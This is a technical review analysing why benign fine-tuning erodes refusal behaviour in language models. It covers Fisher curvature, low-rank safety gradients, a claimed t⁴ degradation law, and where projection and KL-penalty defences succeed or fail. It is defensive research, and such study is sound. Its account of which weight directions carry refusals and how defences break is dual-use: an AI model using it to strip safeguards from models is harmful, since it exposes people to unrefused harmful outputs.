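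Freezing the weights that most affect refusal can fail because gradient descent can produce the same effect through small changes to many other weights. Suppose the log-odds of refusing depend on one weight with a coefficient of 10 and on 10,000 other weights with a coefficient of 0.1 each. Lowering the first weight by 0.22 reduces the log-odds by 2.2. If that weight is frozen, lowering each of the others by 0.0022 has the same effect, and the total length of that move is √10,000 × 0.0022 = 0.22, the same as before. Each weight with a small coefficient looks unimportant, but together they form a direction to which the log-odds are as sensitive as they are to the frozen weight.

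### The shape of safety gradients

A layer's gradient is a matrix with the same shape as its weight matrix, so a singular value decomposition (SVD) can split it into simple patterns ordered by size. The gradient's rank is the number of patterns it needs. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety gradients have low rank, while task gradients spread over a much larger space. The two often have negative cosine similarity, which means that learning the task works against refusing. The paper also reports that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction, and it proposes a training method that removes the conflicting part of each task gradient.

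In *Safety at One Shot*, an overlapping team (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the safety gradient's squared size lies in its 20 largest patterns. The share was 86% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The main patterns in the gradient from one general refusal also overlapped strongly with those in the average gradient over the team's safety examples, scoring 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a complete match.

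The method itself produces some of this low rank, because each token adds only one pattern to a layer's gradient. The gradient from a 30-token example therefore has a rank of at most 30, whatever the example's subject. The reported shares probably describe an average over many examples, since they still rise between the top 100 and the top 1,000 patterns, which a single short example could not produce. Even so, refusals are short and similar to one another, which may explain part of the contrast with task gradients. Behaviour is better evidence, because a correction built from only the top 20 patterns of the refusal gradient restored safety to its earlier level in models fine-tuned on harmful data.

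The number of patterns also differs from the number of sensitive directions. One gradient is a single direction in weight space, however many patterns its matrix contains. Conversely, if a layer's safety signals use only 20 of its 4,096 output dimensions, 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 independent weight changes could still affect them. Springer and colleagues prove that, in general, r output dimensions in a layer of width d give a Fisher matrix with a rank of at most r × d. In this example, the bound is only 0.5% of the layer's 16.8 million weight dimensions, but it still allows tens of thousands of sensitive directions.

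The negative correlation also needs careful interpretation because the safety gradient in *Safety at One Shot* points towards a particular refusal text. This gradient can be far from zero even in a model that would refuse with different wording. A task gradient that opposes it may make the model less likely to refuse, or only less likely to use that particular wording.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested whether the Fisher cost tracks harm after real fine-tuning. The full matrix F is too large to compute, so they treated each weight matrix separately and used a random projection R to compress its entries to 4,096 numbers. They estimated F from gradients on 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a public set of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues,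 so only the drop within those 100 is evidence of low rank.

For a weight change ΔW, the Overlap Score is

OS = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW)),

where vec(ΔW) lists the entries of ΔW in one long vector. Apart from a factor of ½, this estimates the Fisher cost of changing that one matrix.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. SamSum contains dialogues to summarise. Two sets were random samples of 100 examples from Alpaca and GSM8K. "Alpaca Top 100" consists of harmless examples that earlier researchers had selected by their gradients because they damage safety. The other three sets contained risky financial advice, bad medical advice and, in "Pure Bad", compliant answers to 100 harmful requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers to all 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

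| Data | All weights, Qwen3-1.7B | All weights, LLaMA-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
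| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the two bad-advice sets had Overlap Scores similar to those of Pure Bad, while SamSum and the random samples scored much lower. The paper cites this as evidence that geometric overlap explains why harmless-looking data break safety. But bad medical advice is harmful content, so the score mainly separated data that teach harmful answers from data that don't.

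The results are weaker on the benign datasets, which are the cases a theory of benign erosion most needs to explain. The score did not clearly separate Alpaca Top 100 from the other benign sets, even though that set raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70, slightly more than the bad medical advice did. Qwen's harmfulness after GSM8K was 3.42, not far below the 3.98 after Pure Bad, yet GSM8K was in the group with much lower scores.

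Under LoRA, the score tracked harm poorly for all kinds of data. The team suggests this is because LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the Fisher matrix of the original model a worse guide. They also suspect that the curvature of the task loss, which the score doesn't measure, matters more under LoRA. Two of the benign LoRA runs on LLaMA, with SamSum and GSM8K, did not increase harmfulness (1.10, against 1.11 before training). This contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. The same data clearly damaged Qwen under LoRA, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

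The random projection may account for some of the failures, as the team acknowledges for Alpaca Top 100. In a weight matrix with ten million entries, an update unrelated to any of the 100 safety gradients would have about one part in 100,000 of its squared length in the space they span. After compression to 4,096 numbers, chance alone raises this share to about 100/4,096, or 2.4%. In the earlier calculation for Alpaca training, a share of less than one part in 10,000 could already explain lost refusals, but that would be too small to distinguish from this chance overlap. Because the score grows with the squared length of the update, it may mostly reflect how far the weights moved when the true overlap is this small.

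Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, using the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. However, the score also uses ΔW, the weight change of a model that has already been fine-tuned. By then, a developer can test the model's refusals directly. To forecast the risk before training, the developer would have to estimate ΔW.

### Do safety and learning share directions?

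Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, asked whether the directions that matter for safety also matter for anything else. They used five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the developer's aligned model and used an SVD to find the main directions of the difference. Several defences try to protect these "alignment directions".

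They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA and on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, and kept only the part of each finished update that lay in the top alignment directions. These directions did not hold more of the harmful update than of the maths update, as would be expected if they were specific to safety. The share of squared length that remained rose in step with the number of directions kept, in the same way for both updates, and random directions gave the same result.

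The part of the update along the alignment directions did affect behaviour more. The next table shows the results when the team kept half of the directions. GPT-4o-mini graded harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5, and the team measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy, aligned → maths-trained | Accuracy with half kept, alignment / random | Harmfulness, aligned → harm-trained | Harmfulness with half kept, alignment / random |
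|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.48 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.15 |

In every model, the alignment directions preserved more of both the maths gain and the harm than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions in general, and that they form a "learning subspace" that is not specific to safety.

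The alignment directions' advantage over random directions is larger for harmfulness than for accuracy in four of the five models, and about the same for both in Llama-3.2 1B. In Llama-2 7B, the alignment directions kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, against 25% for random directions, and 60% of the gain in accuracy, against 50%. Rounding makes the accuracy figures imprecise, but the results are consistent with some specialisation.

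In another experiment, closer to how a defence would work, the team trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Both harmfulness and maths accuracy fell. Removing these directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness no faster.

They also compared the main directions of different updates, using a score that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. In the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most with each other. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the strongest in any layer, although these two change safety in opposite ways. One possible reason is that maths and harmful training started from the same aligned model and used the same kind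 of supervised training, so their updates may share changes unrelated to harm.

To isolate safety from everything else that alignment teaches, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails. They again found no separate safety subspace, but this training made the models only slightly safer. In Llama-2 7B, it lowered the harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74. The result is therefore weak evidence about models with strong refusals.

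If safety and learning share their most sensitive directions, this would explain why fine-tuning on an unrelated task erodes safety more than a random change to the weights does. Gradient descent favours directions in which the model's outputs change easily, and some of those would also control refusals. The overlap would also limit any defence that blocks movement in those directions, because blocking it would prevent some of the learning too.

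### Few directions with several uses

Refusals can depend strongly on a small share of the possible directions (low rank) while other behaviour depends on the same directions (lack of separability). Suppose a model has two weights, a and c, that both start at 0. Let the log-odds of refusing be 2.2 + 10a, so that refusals depend on just one direction, and let a task score be −8a + 6c. The shortest move that raises the task score by 1 is (−0.08, 0.06), which has a length of 0.1. It lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 80%, even though the task has nothing to do with refusals.

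In this example, the task can still be learned safely. Leaving a unchanged and raising c by 0.167 gives the same task score, but the update is two thirds longer. If the task score depended only on a, no safe route would exist. Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and damage from plain fine-tuning doesn't mean that no safe route exists.

The pruning results also suggest partial overlap. After setting aside the many directions that matter for both refusals and performance on ordinary tests, Wei and colleagues found some that matter only for refusals. The top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for ordinary instructions overlapped more in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, than in the layers that process each token separately. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, two of the attention matrices also tended to have the highest Overlap Scores.

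The apparent conflict with Ponkshe and colleagues arises partly because the experiments measured usefulness differently. The pruning experiment tested whether the model kept abilities it already had, while the projection experiments tested whether it kept newly learned maths. A direction that existing abilities don't need may still be useful for learning something new. The method in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, by Gu, Wang and Mao, relies on the more optimistic possibility that some directions contribute only to safety. It looks for these directions so that safety training does less harm to other abilities.

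The negative result from Ponkshe and colleagues also applies only to linear subspaces, although an earlier version of the paper had the broader title *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The experiments mainly tested the subspaces in which alignment moved the weights furthest. These may not be the directions of highest safety curvature, because training can move weights a long way in directions that barely affect the model's behavior. Neither Ponkshe and colleagues nor Springer and colleagues removed the leading Fisher directions from a benign update and then measured both refusals and task performance. That experiment would directly test whether the most safety-sensitive directions are also needed for learning.

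## How curvature can turn a harmless update toward safety-relevant directions

Fine-tuning can damage refusals even when its first step doesn't affect them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues build on this to argue that the curvature of the task loss bends the training path into the safety-sensitive subspace, and that the damage then grows with the fourth power of training time. A model with two weights is enough to show that the mechanism is real. But the proof has a gap, and the paper's claim that existing defences are inadequate doesn't follow from its theorems.

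### Why a training path bends

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights θ*, and H its Hessian there. With learning rate η, the first step moves the weights by −ηg. The second step uses the gradient at the new point, which is about g − ηHg, because H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The third uses about g − 2ηHg, and so on. After k steps, the total movement is

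θ − θ* ≈ −kηg + ½k(k − 1)η²Hg.

Springer and colleagues work with gradient flow, the limit of very many tiny steps, in which t = kη acts as training time. The formula becomes

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³),

where O(t³) is a remainder no larger than a constant times t³ when t is small. The same pattern describes a thrown ball, whose position depends on its starting velocity times t and on half its acceleration times t². Here −g is the starting velocity and Hg is the acceleration. If Hg is parallel to g, the path stays straight at first. Otherwise it bends, and it can bend towards directions that g itself avoids.

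Real training only approximates this. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately. An Adam step can therefore have a component in the sensitive subspace even when the gradient has none.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical facts, each with its own Fisher matrix. For refusals, this is the safety Fisher matrix F. Let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector inside the d-dimensional safety-sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition (AIC) has three parts:

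- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the task gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the acceleration does have one, ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

The matrix square root F^½ stretches each direction by the square root of its curvature, so half the squared length of F^½Δθ is the KL estimate, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Therefore γ measures how strongly the bend affects refusals, which depends on both the size of the bend and the curvature in its direction.

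From these conditions the paper derives a lower bound on the drift into the sensitive subspace:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − ε√λ_max t − O(t³).

A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the safety loss from such a drift. This loss, the average KL divergence from the aligned model on harmful requests, is at least half the square of the left-hand side, minus a remainder of order ‖θ − θ*‖³. Drift that grows as t² should then produce a safety loss that grows as t⁴. The paper's main result is that the loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴.

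If g already has a clear component in the sensitive subspace, no acceleration is needed. The drift grows as t and the safety loss as t². Springer and colleagues regard this as the simpler case, typical of tasks that directly change the safety behaviour. They apply their theory only to tasks that look unrelated to safety.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has a weight x that the task needs and a weight s that refusals depend on. Let the task loss be −x − hxs and the safety loss ½λs², and start both weights at zero. The task gradient there is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and doesn't affect safety.

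The term hxs means that raising s makes each unit of x worth more to the task. While x is zero this makes no difference, but once x has grown, the task loss also falls when s rises. Under gradient flow, x ≈ t and s grows at a rate of hx ≈ ht. Therefore

s ≈ ½ht² and safety loss ≈ λh²t⁴/8.

With λ = 100 and h = 0.1, the safety loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and about 2 at t = 2. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, a KL of 0.125 could mean that its refusal rate falls to 69%, and a KL of 2 could mean that it falls to 8%.

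For comparison, let the task loss be −x − 0.05s instead. Now the gradient has a small component along s from the start, s = 0.05t, and the safety loss is 0.125t². The coefficient 0.05 makes the two losses equal at t = 1:

| Training time t | Safety loss, coupling only | Safety loss, overlap from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16 under coupling and by 4 under initial overlap. Coupling looks safer early in training but is worse later, so a short trial run could be falsely reassuring.

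A real task gradient is unlikely to be exactly orthogonal to the sensitive subspace. If the task loss is −x − bs − hxs, then s ≈ bt + ½ht², and the curvature term ½ht² exceeds the initial overlap term bt only after t = 2b/h. With b = 0.005 and h = 0.1, only 0.0025% of the gradient's squared length lies along s, yet the overlap term is larger until t = 0.1. Safety degradation therefore grows roughly as t² at first and approaches t⁴ later. The paper's corollary gives t⁴ growth from t = 0 onwards, which requires ε to be zero, although its proof includes the condition that the quadratic part of the drift must first overtake the linear part.

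### Gaps in the proof

A small error concerns λ. In the example, γ = √λ × h = 1, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct loss of 0.125 at t = 1. The corollary multiplies this by λ again, which would make the loss a hundred times too large. The definition of γ already includes F^½, and with it the curvature. The corollary's own proof ends with γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. (In the paper's introduction, γ measures only how far the weights drift, and there λγ² is correct.)

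The remainder in the cost theorem is a more serious problem. The distance from θ* grows linearly with t, so a remainder of order ‖θ − θ*‖³ is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. If the constant in the remainder is 1 and γ = 1, the lower bound on the safety loss is t⁴/8 − t³, which is negative until t = 8. KL is never negative, so a negative lower bound adds no information. A larger t doesn't help, because the expansion is reliable only close to θ*.

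The t⁴ growth can be rescued under a stricter assumption. Suppose that moving along g changes no safety output to first order, so that ∇log π(y|x) · g = 0 for every harmful request x and every answer y. Let z be the change in log π(y|x) along the training path. Its term in t is then zero, which leaves

z ≈ ½t² [∇log π · Hg + gᵀ(∇²log π)g].

For small changes, KL is half the average of z² over the aligned model's answers, so

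KL ≈ (t⁴/8) × E[(∇log π · Hg + gᵀ(∇²log π)g)²].

There is no t³ term, and the leading loss is indeed of order t⁴. But only one of the two terms in the bracket, ∇log π · Hg, appears in the AIC. It comes from the bend in the training path, and its average square is ‖F^½Hg‖², the quantity on which γ is based. The other term, gᵀ(∇²log π)g, would be present even if the path were straight, because the log-probability of an answer can itself curve along a line. This term can add to the effect of the bend or cancel it.

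The two-weight model shows both outcomes if the safety loss becomes ½λ(s + cx²)². (A model that outputs a normally distributed number with mean 10(s + cx²) and variance 1 has exactly this KL when λ = 100.) At the starting point, F has all its curvature along s, whatever the value of c. Along the path, s + cx² ≈ (½h + c)t². With c = 0.05, the two terms add up, and the safety loss at t = 1 rises from 0.125 to 0.5. With c = −0.05, they cancel, and the loss is below 0.000001 at t = 1 and about 0.0002 at t = 2, where the theory predicts 2. The safe region is then a curved valley, and the training path happens to curve with it. All three parts of the AIC still hold, with the same λ and γ as before and ε = 0, but the loss no longer grows as t⁴.

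An appendix to the paper comes close to excluding this case. It allows the safety-sensitive subspace to rotate as the weights move, as it does here. At the point (x, s), the sensitive direction is (2cx, 1), so it tilts as x grows. The appendix subtracts a term ρt² to account for the rotation, where ρ depends on how quickly F changes, which leaves a drift of at least (½γ − ρ)t². This lower bound is positive only if γ > 2ρ, although the paper requires only γ > ρ. In the example with c = −0.05, the bound used in the proof gives ρ = 2 and γ is only 1, so the case meets neither condition.

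Rotation of the sensitive subspace adds a correction of order t², the same order as the drift itself, and the correction can be larger than the drift. The main text understates this when it describes the effect as "constant-factor and lower-order corrections". A sound version of the result therefore needs a fourth requirement, that the sensitive subspace turns slowly compared with the bend in the training path.

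### A more cautious version

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment under the AIC "structurally inevitable" and describe alignment's fragility as an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent. An abstract dated 14 June 2026 is worded more cautiously. It appears in a listing for Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which belongs to a paper on adversarial attacks, so the listing has probably combined two papers. The abstract describes the same theory as the February version, and all four people named in the listing also worked on that version.

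The February abstract said that curvature "systematically" steered training into sensitive regions, and it called the effect "invisible to all existing defenses". The June abstract says instead that curvature "can induce" drift, and it gives conditions under which "static first-order protection can fail". It describes the three properties as "sufficient to guarantee degradation" when they are present. It also makes a milder experimental claim, that the Fisher matrix provides a proxy for how much safety degrades.

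The February theorems were already conditional, so changing "inevitable" to "sufficient" has little effect on the mathematics. The change matters because real fine-tuning may meet a sufficient condition often or rarely. A task that doesn't meet it might do no harm, or might still erode refusals because its updates overlap with safety-relevant directions from the start. Even "sufficient" is too strong for the three parts of the condition as the February paper defines them, because the example with c = −0.05 meets all three without the predicted loss. The word would be accurate if the revised definition also limited rotation.

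### What projection can and cannot stop

Several defences remove the part of each task update that lies in a safety subspace. Springer and colleagues argue that this protects only temporarily, because curvature bends the training path back toward the subspace unless the projection is updated as the subspace changes. However, their drift theorem describes gradient flow without projection.

If we remove the s component of the gradient at every step in the original example, where the safety loss is ½λs², both the weight s and the safety loss stay at zero for as long as training continues. By t = 2, this reduces the improvement in the task loss by less than 3%. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If every step is −η(I − P)g, with g recomputed at each new point and P fixed, then P(θ − θ*) remains exactly zero whatever the Hessian is, because curvature acts only by changing the gradient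 at later steps, and the projection removes the sensitive part of those gradients too.

Projecting only at the start has no effect in this example. The first gradient is (−1, 0), which has no s component to remove, so training follows the same path as with no defence, and the loss at t = 2 is still 2. Any check that uses only gradients measured on the aligned model can fail in the same way, including a filter that accepts a dataset because its initial gradient is orthogonal to safety.

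Projection also fails when the sensitive subspace is badly estimated. Suppose the estimated sensitive direction is tilted five degrees from the true one. Training then moves at right angles to the wrong direction, and s changes by about 0.09 for each unit of x. The safety loss grows as t² from the start and is about 1.5 at t = 2, not much better than with no projection. In a real model, the subspace is estimated from a few examples in a space of billions of dimensions, so such errors are a serious concern.

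Rotation of the subspace is the remaining problem. The safety loss ½λ(s + cx²)² again provides a test, and the table gives the loss at t = 2 for four ways of training:

| Projection | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.1 | 0.0002 |
| Every step, subspace fixed at the start | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Every step, subspace recomputed once, at t = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every step, subspace recomputed continuously | 0 | 0 | 0 |

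With a fixed subspace, the projection holds s at zero while cx² keeps growing, so some damage remains whenever c is not zero. For c = −0.05, the projection makes training more harmful because it stops the weights from following the curved valley. Recomputing the subspace halfway through cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter. Continuous recomputation removes the loss in the limit of tiny steps, and with 20 steps of 0.1 the loss would be under 0.01.

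The argument about defences therefore depends on how fast the sensitive subspace rotates during real fine-tuning, and little on curvature coupling. LoRA gives good reason to expect some rotation. B usually starts at zero, which makes the added term BA zero too. Changing A then has no effect on the model, so the Fisher matrix has zero curvature along A. Once B has grown, changes to A do affect the output. For example, if A and B are single numbers that start at a = 1 and b = 0, the model is at first sensitive only to b. If b grows to 0.5 while a stays at 1, the most sensitive direction turns by about 27 degrees. A subspace computed from B and A before training would miss this rotation.

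Evidence from real models is indirect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that the largest safety eigenvalue in a model's last layer was about 11 times as high after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, so F can change substantially. But an eigenvalue can grow without its direction turning. *RefusalGuard* describes a more direct check, which involves re-estimating the directions that control refusal at several checkpoints and comparing the space they span with the original one. It does this for activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so the result would not directly give the rotation in weight space.

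Some recent methods project every update. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one projection matrix for each protected layer from the aligned model and multiplies every weight update by it, to keep the layer's output on harmful prompts unchanged. For a single layer with fixed inputs, this works for updates of any size, because the output is a linear function of the weights. But each layer's inputs come from the layers before it, and if those layers change, the inputs on harmful prompts may move outside the space that the matrix protects. The method also constrains the activations, which could limit this problem.

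*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also updates the subspace. It trains a model with LoRA on medical, legal and coding data in turn, and computes a Fisher matrix for the LoRA weights from 500 safety examples. It keeps enough leading eigenvectors to cover 90% of the total curvature and removes the task gradient's component in their span at every step, more strictly in layers with high curvature. After each domain, it recomputes the eigenvectors, combines them with the old ones and keeps the main directions of the combined set. The subspace is fixed within a domain, so the schedule resembles the third row of the table.

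On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 85.2 with this method, and to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA. That is hard to reconcile with the view that projection is bound to fail, but it doesn't test projection alone. The method also adds a KL penalty on the safety examples at every step, and it doesn't project the gradient of that penalty. Any model whose refusal rate fell too far also got a round of extra safety training, though this was needed only 3 times in 15. Guo, Wu and Yiu expect changes in shared representations to cause some indirect damage despite the projection. Their experiments also used a version of Adam, which can move part of the step back into the protected subspace if it rescales the gradient after the projection.

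A KL penalty can be applied without knowing the subspace. In the theory of Springer and colleagues, the safety loss is defined as the KL divergence on harmful requests, so keeping this KL below a limit keeps the safety loss below the same limit, however the landscape curves. Even a weak penalty helps in the two-weight example, where adding a tenth of the safety loss ½λs² to the task loss keeps s near 0.02 at t = 2, and the safety loss near 0.02 instead of 2. However, the penalty covers only the requests used to compute it, so limiting how much the model's answers to the fine-tuning questions change gives no such protection for harmful requests.

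### What has been measured

Springer and colleagues tested only one of the three parts of the AIC, low-rank sensitivity. The steep fall in their Fisher eigenvalues supports it, though they used a sample of only 100 gradients. Guo and colleagues independently found a similar concentration. Across the weight matrices they examined, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. By their criterion, the effective rank was 8 for refusals and 11 for science. They also used 100 examples for each estimate. These results support the claim that safety curvature is concentrated, but the curvature for science questions is nearly as concentrated, so low rank alone cannot explain why refusals are so fragile.

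Springer and colleagues did not report the initial overlap ‖Pg‖, the coupling γ or the safety loss at successive points in training. Their Overlap Score uses the total weight update, which includes both the straight part of the path and the bend, so we can't tell from a high score which of them caused the damage.

They describe the curvature calculation as computationally prohibitive, though they also propose that practitioners estimate γ before training. The full Hessian of a large model is indeed out of reach, but γ depends only on the single vector Hg, and two gradients are enough to approximate it:

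Hg ≈ [g(θ*) − g(θ* − δg)] / δ, for a small δ.

The average of (∇log π · Hg)² over harmful requests and the aligned model's own answers then estimates ‖F^½Hg‖² without building F. Rounding errors and noise between batches would make the estimate less precise, but it requires only modest computation. The same method can estimate gᵀ(∇²log π)g, the term missing from the AIC, by comparing the gradients of log π at the same two points.

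The t⁴ curve would be even easier to check. A team could train at a constant learning rate, save the model after 10, 20 and 40 steps, and measure the KL divergence from the aligned model on a fixed set of harmful requests. Each doubling of the step count should multiply the KL by about 16 if coupling dominates, or by about 4 if initial overlap dominates. No one appears to have published this measurement. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which introduces a method for selecting fine-tuning data, compares the drift it predicts for each run with the KL divergence measured afterwards. But it uses rank correlation, which only tests whether the prediction puts the runs in the right order, so it cannot distinguish t² from t⁴ because both increase with t.

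Springer and colleagues offer the quartic law as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden. Such failures are weak evidence for the law, because an all-or-nothing test of refusal can also make a smooth t² loss look like a sudden collapse.

Benign fine-tuning may not need a second-order explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that task and safety gradients often have a negative cosine, which suggests first-order overlap. Even an overlap small enough to pass for orthogonality in most tests could explain the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen for low gradient conflict still eroded refusals substantially. This would fit curvature coupling, but even the examples with the least conflict in a dataset may still have some.

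One experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would start with the aligned model and move its weights in a straight line along −g, where g is the initial task gradient, as far as ordinary fine-tuning moves them. If this weakened refusals about as much as ordinary fine-tuning does, the bend in the training path would not be needed to explain the damage. If refusals held up on the straight line but failed after ordinary fine-tuning, the later changes in the gradient would be responsible. Measurements of γ could then show whether curvature at the starting point predicts which tasks do the most harm.

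## Whether safety is erased or overridden

Overlap and curvature can explain how a harmless update reaches the weight directions that control refusals, but not whether the update erases what safety training added or leaves it in place and adds something new that outweighs it.

If a model can only refuse or comply, its log-odds of refusing can be written as r − c, where r is a score for refusing and c is a score for complying. With r = 4 and c = 1.8, the log-odds are 2.2 and the model refuses 90% of the time. Fine-tuning could lower r to 1.8 or raise c to 4. Either change brings the refusal rate down to 50%, so we can't tell which one happened from the refusal rate alone. If r has survived, a small correction to c would restore the original behaviour, but if r has gone, the developer has to teach the model to refuse again.

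To refuse harmful requests, a model has to be able to recognise them, and recognising them has to lead it to refuse. Pre-training can teach the recognition, because ordinary text is full of descriptions of harm, so safety training may mostly teach the model to respond by refusing. If so, a model could lose everything it learned from safety training and still recognise harmful requests.

### A pull toward earlier behaviour

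Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, argue that later training tends to carry a model back toward its behaviour before alignment. In their account, a large early phase of training creates a dominant region of behaviour, and alignment moves the model only a short way out of it. They cannot observe this region directly, so they measure a stand-in, which they call a "witness". The reversion direction, v_rev, points back toward the witness. They derive it from the model's training history, without needing to know which directions control refusals.

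They then compared v_rev with the drift in the model's activations during fine-tuning. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 at both step 20 and step 100. This one direction accounted for 18% of the drift's squared length after the first update and 42% by step 20. The cosine exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions in all 24 combinations of run and step that they checked.

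That comparison is a weak test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for these models' activations, the 99th percentile of the cosine between random directions is only about 0.036. Real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, so two unrelated changes can easily have a larger cosine than that. A stricter test would use the drift from fine-tuning that leaves refusals intact as the comparison.

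The blocking experiment is better evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along v_rev, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss in task performance. The final cosine between the drift and v_rev changed from 0.65 to −0.21. Removing the v_rev component exactly would have left a cosine of zero, so the drift now pointed away from v_rev, and part of the improvement may come from pushing the model further from its old behaviour than alignment had. They describe v_rev as a cause of early reversion in their setup and don't claim that it is the only safety direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that several perpendicular directions in activation space jointly control safety behaviour in Llama 3 8B, so blocking one direction could well leave some of the damage.

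The cosine of 0.43 after the first update also bears on curvature coupling. A single step has no bend, so this value means that the model in these runs was heading back toward its earlier behaviour from the start. But the cosine compares activations and doesn't measure how much of the weight update lay in the safety-sensitive subspace.

### Why the shorter phase might give way first

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, derive a pull of this kind from the sizes of the datasets. They treat a language model as a compressor, because a model that gives a text a high probability can encode it in few bits. In their theorem, a model learns from a large dataset D₁ (pre-training), a much smaller D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens faster than the fit to the pre-training data, by a factor of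 about

k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the model to two springs in series, a stiff one for the pretraining data and a soft one for the alignment data. A pull puts the same force on both, so if the alignment spring is a thousand times softer, it stretches a thousand times as far.

The theorem applies to a model that learns all three datasets together, so their order plays no part. In practice D₃ comes last, and gradient descent uses neither of the other two while the model learns it. The result also depends on an assumed probability distribution within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. (There is a sign problem too. The paper defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so the increases in the theorem would mean better compression, while the text reads them as worse.)

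In a more direct test, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning base models, then trained each checkpoint on answers from another. The training loss was lower when a later checkpoint was trained on an earlier one's answers than the other way round. This held in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was 0.0002. However, the two directions use different target texts, so the earlier checkpoints' answers may be easier to predict.

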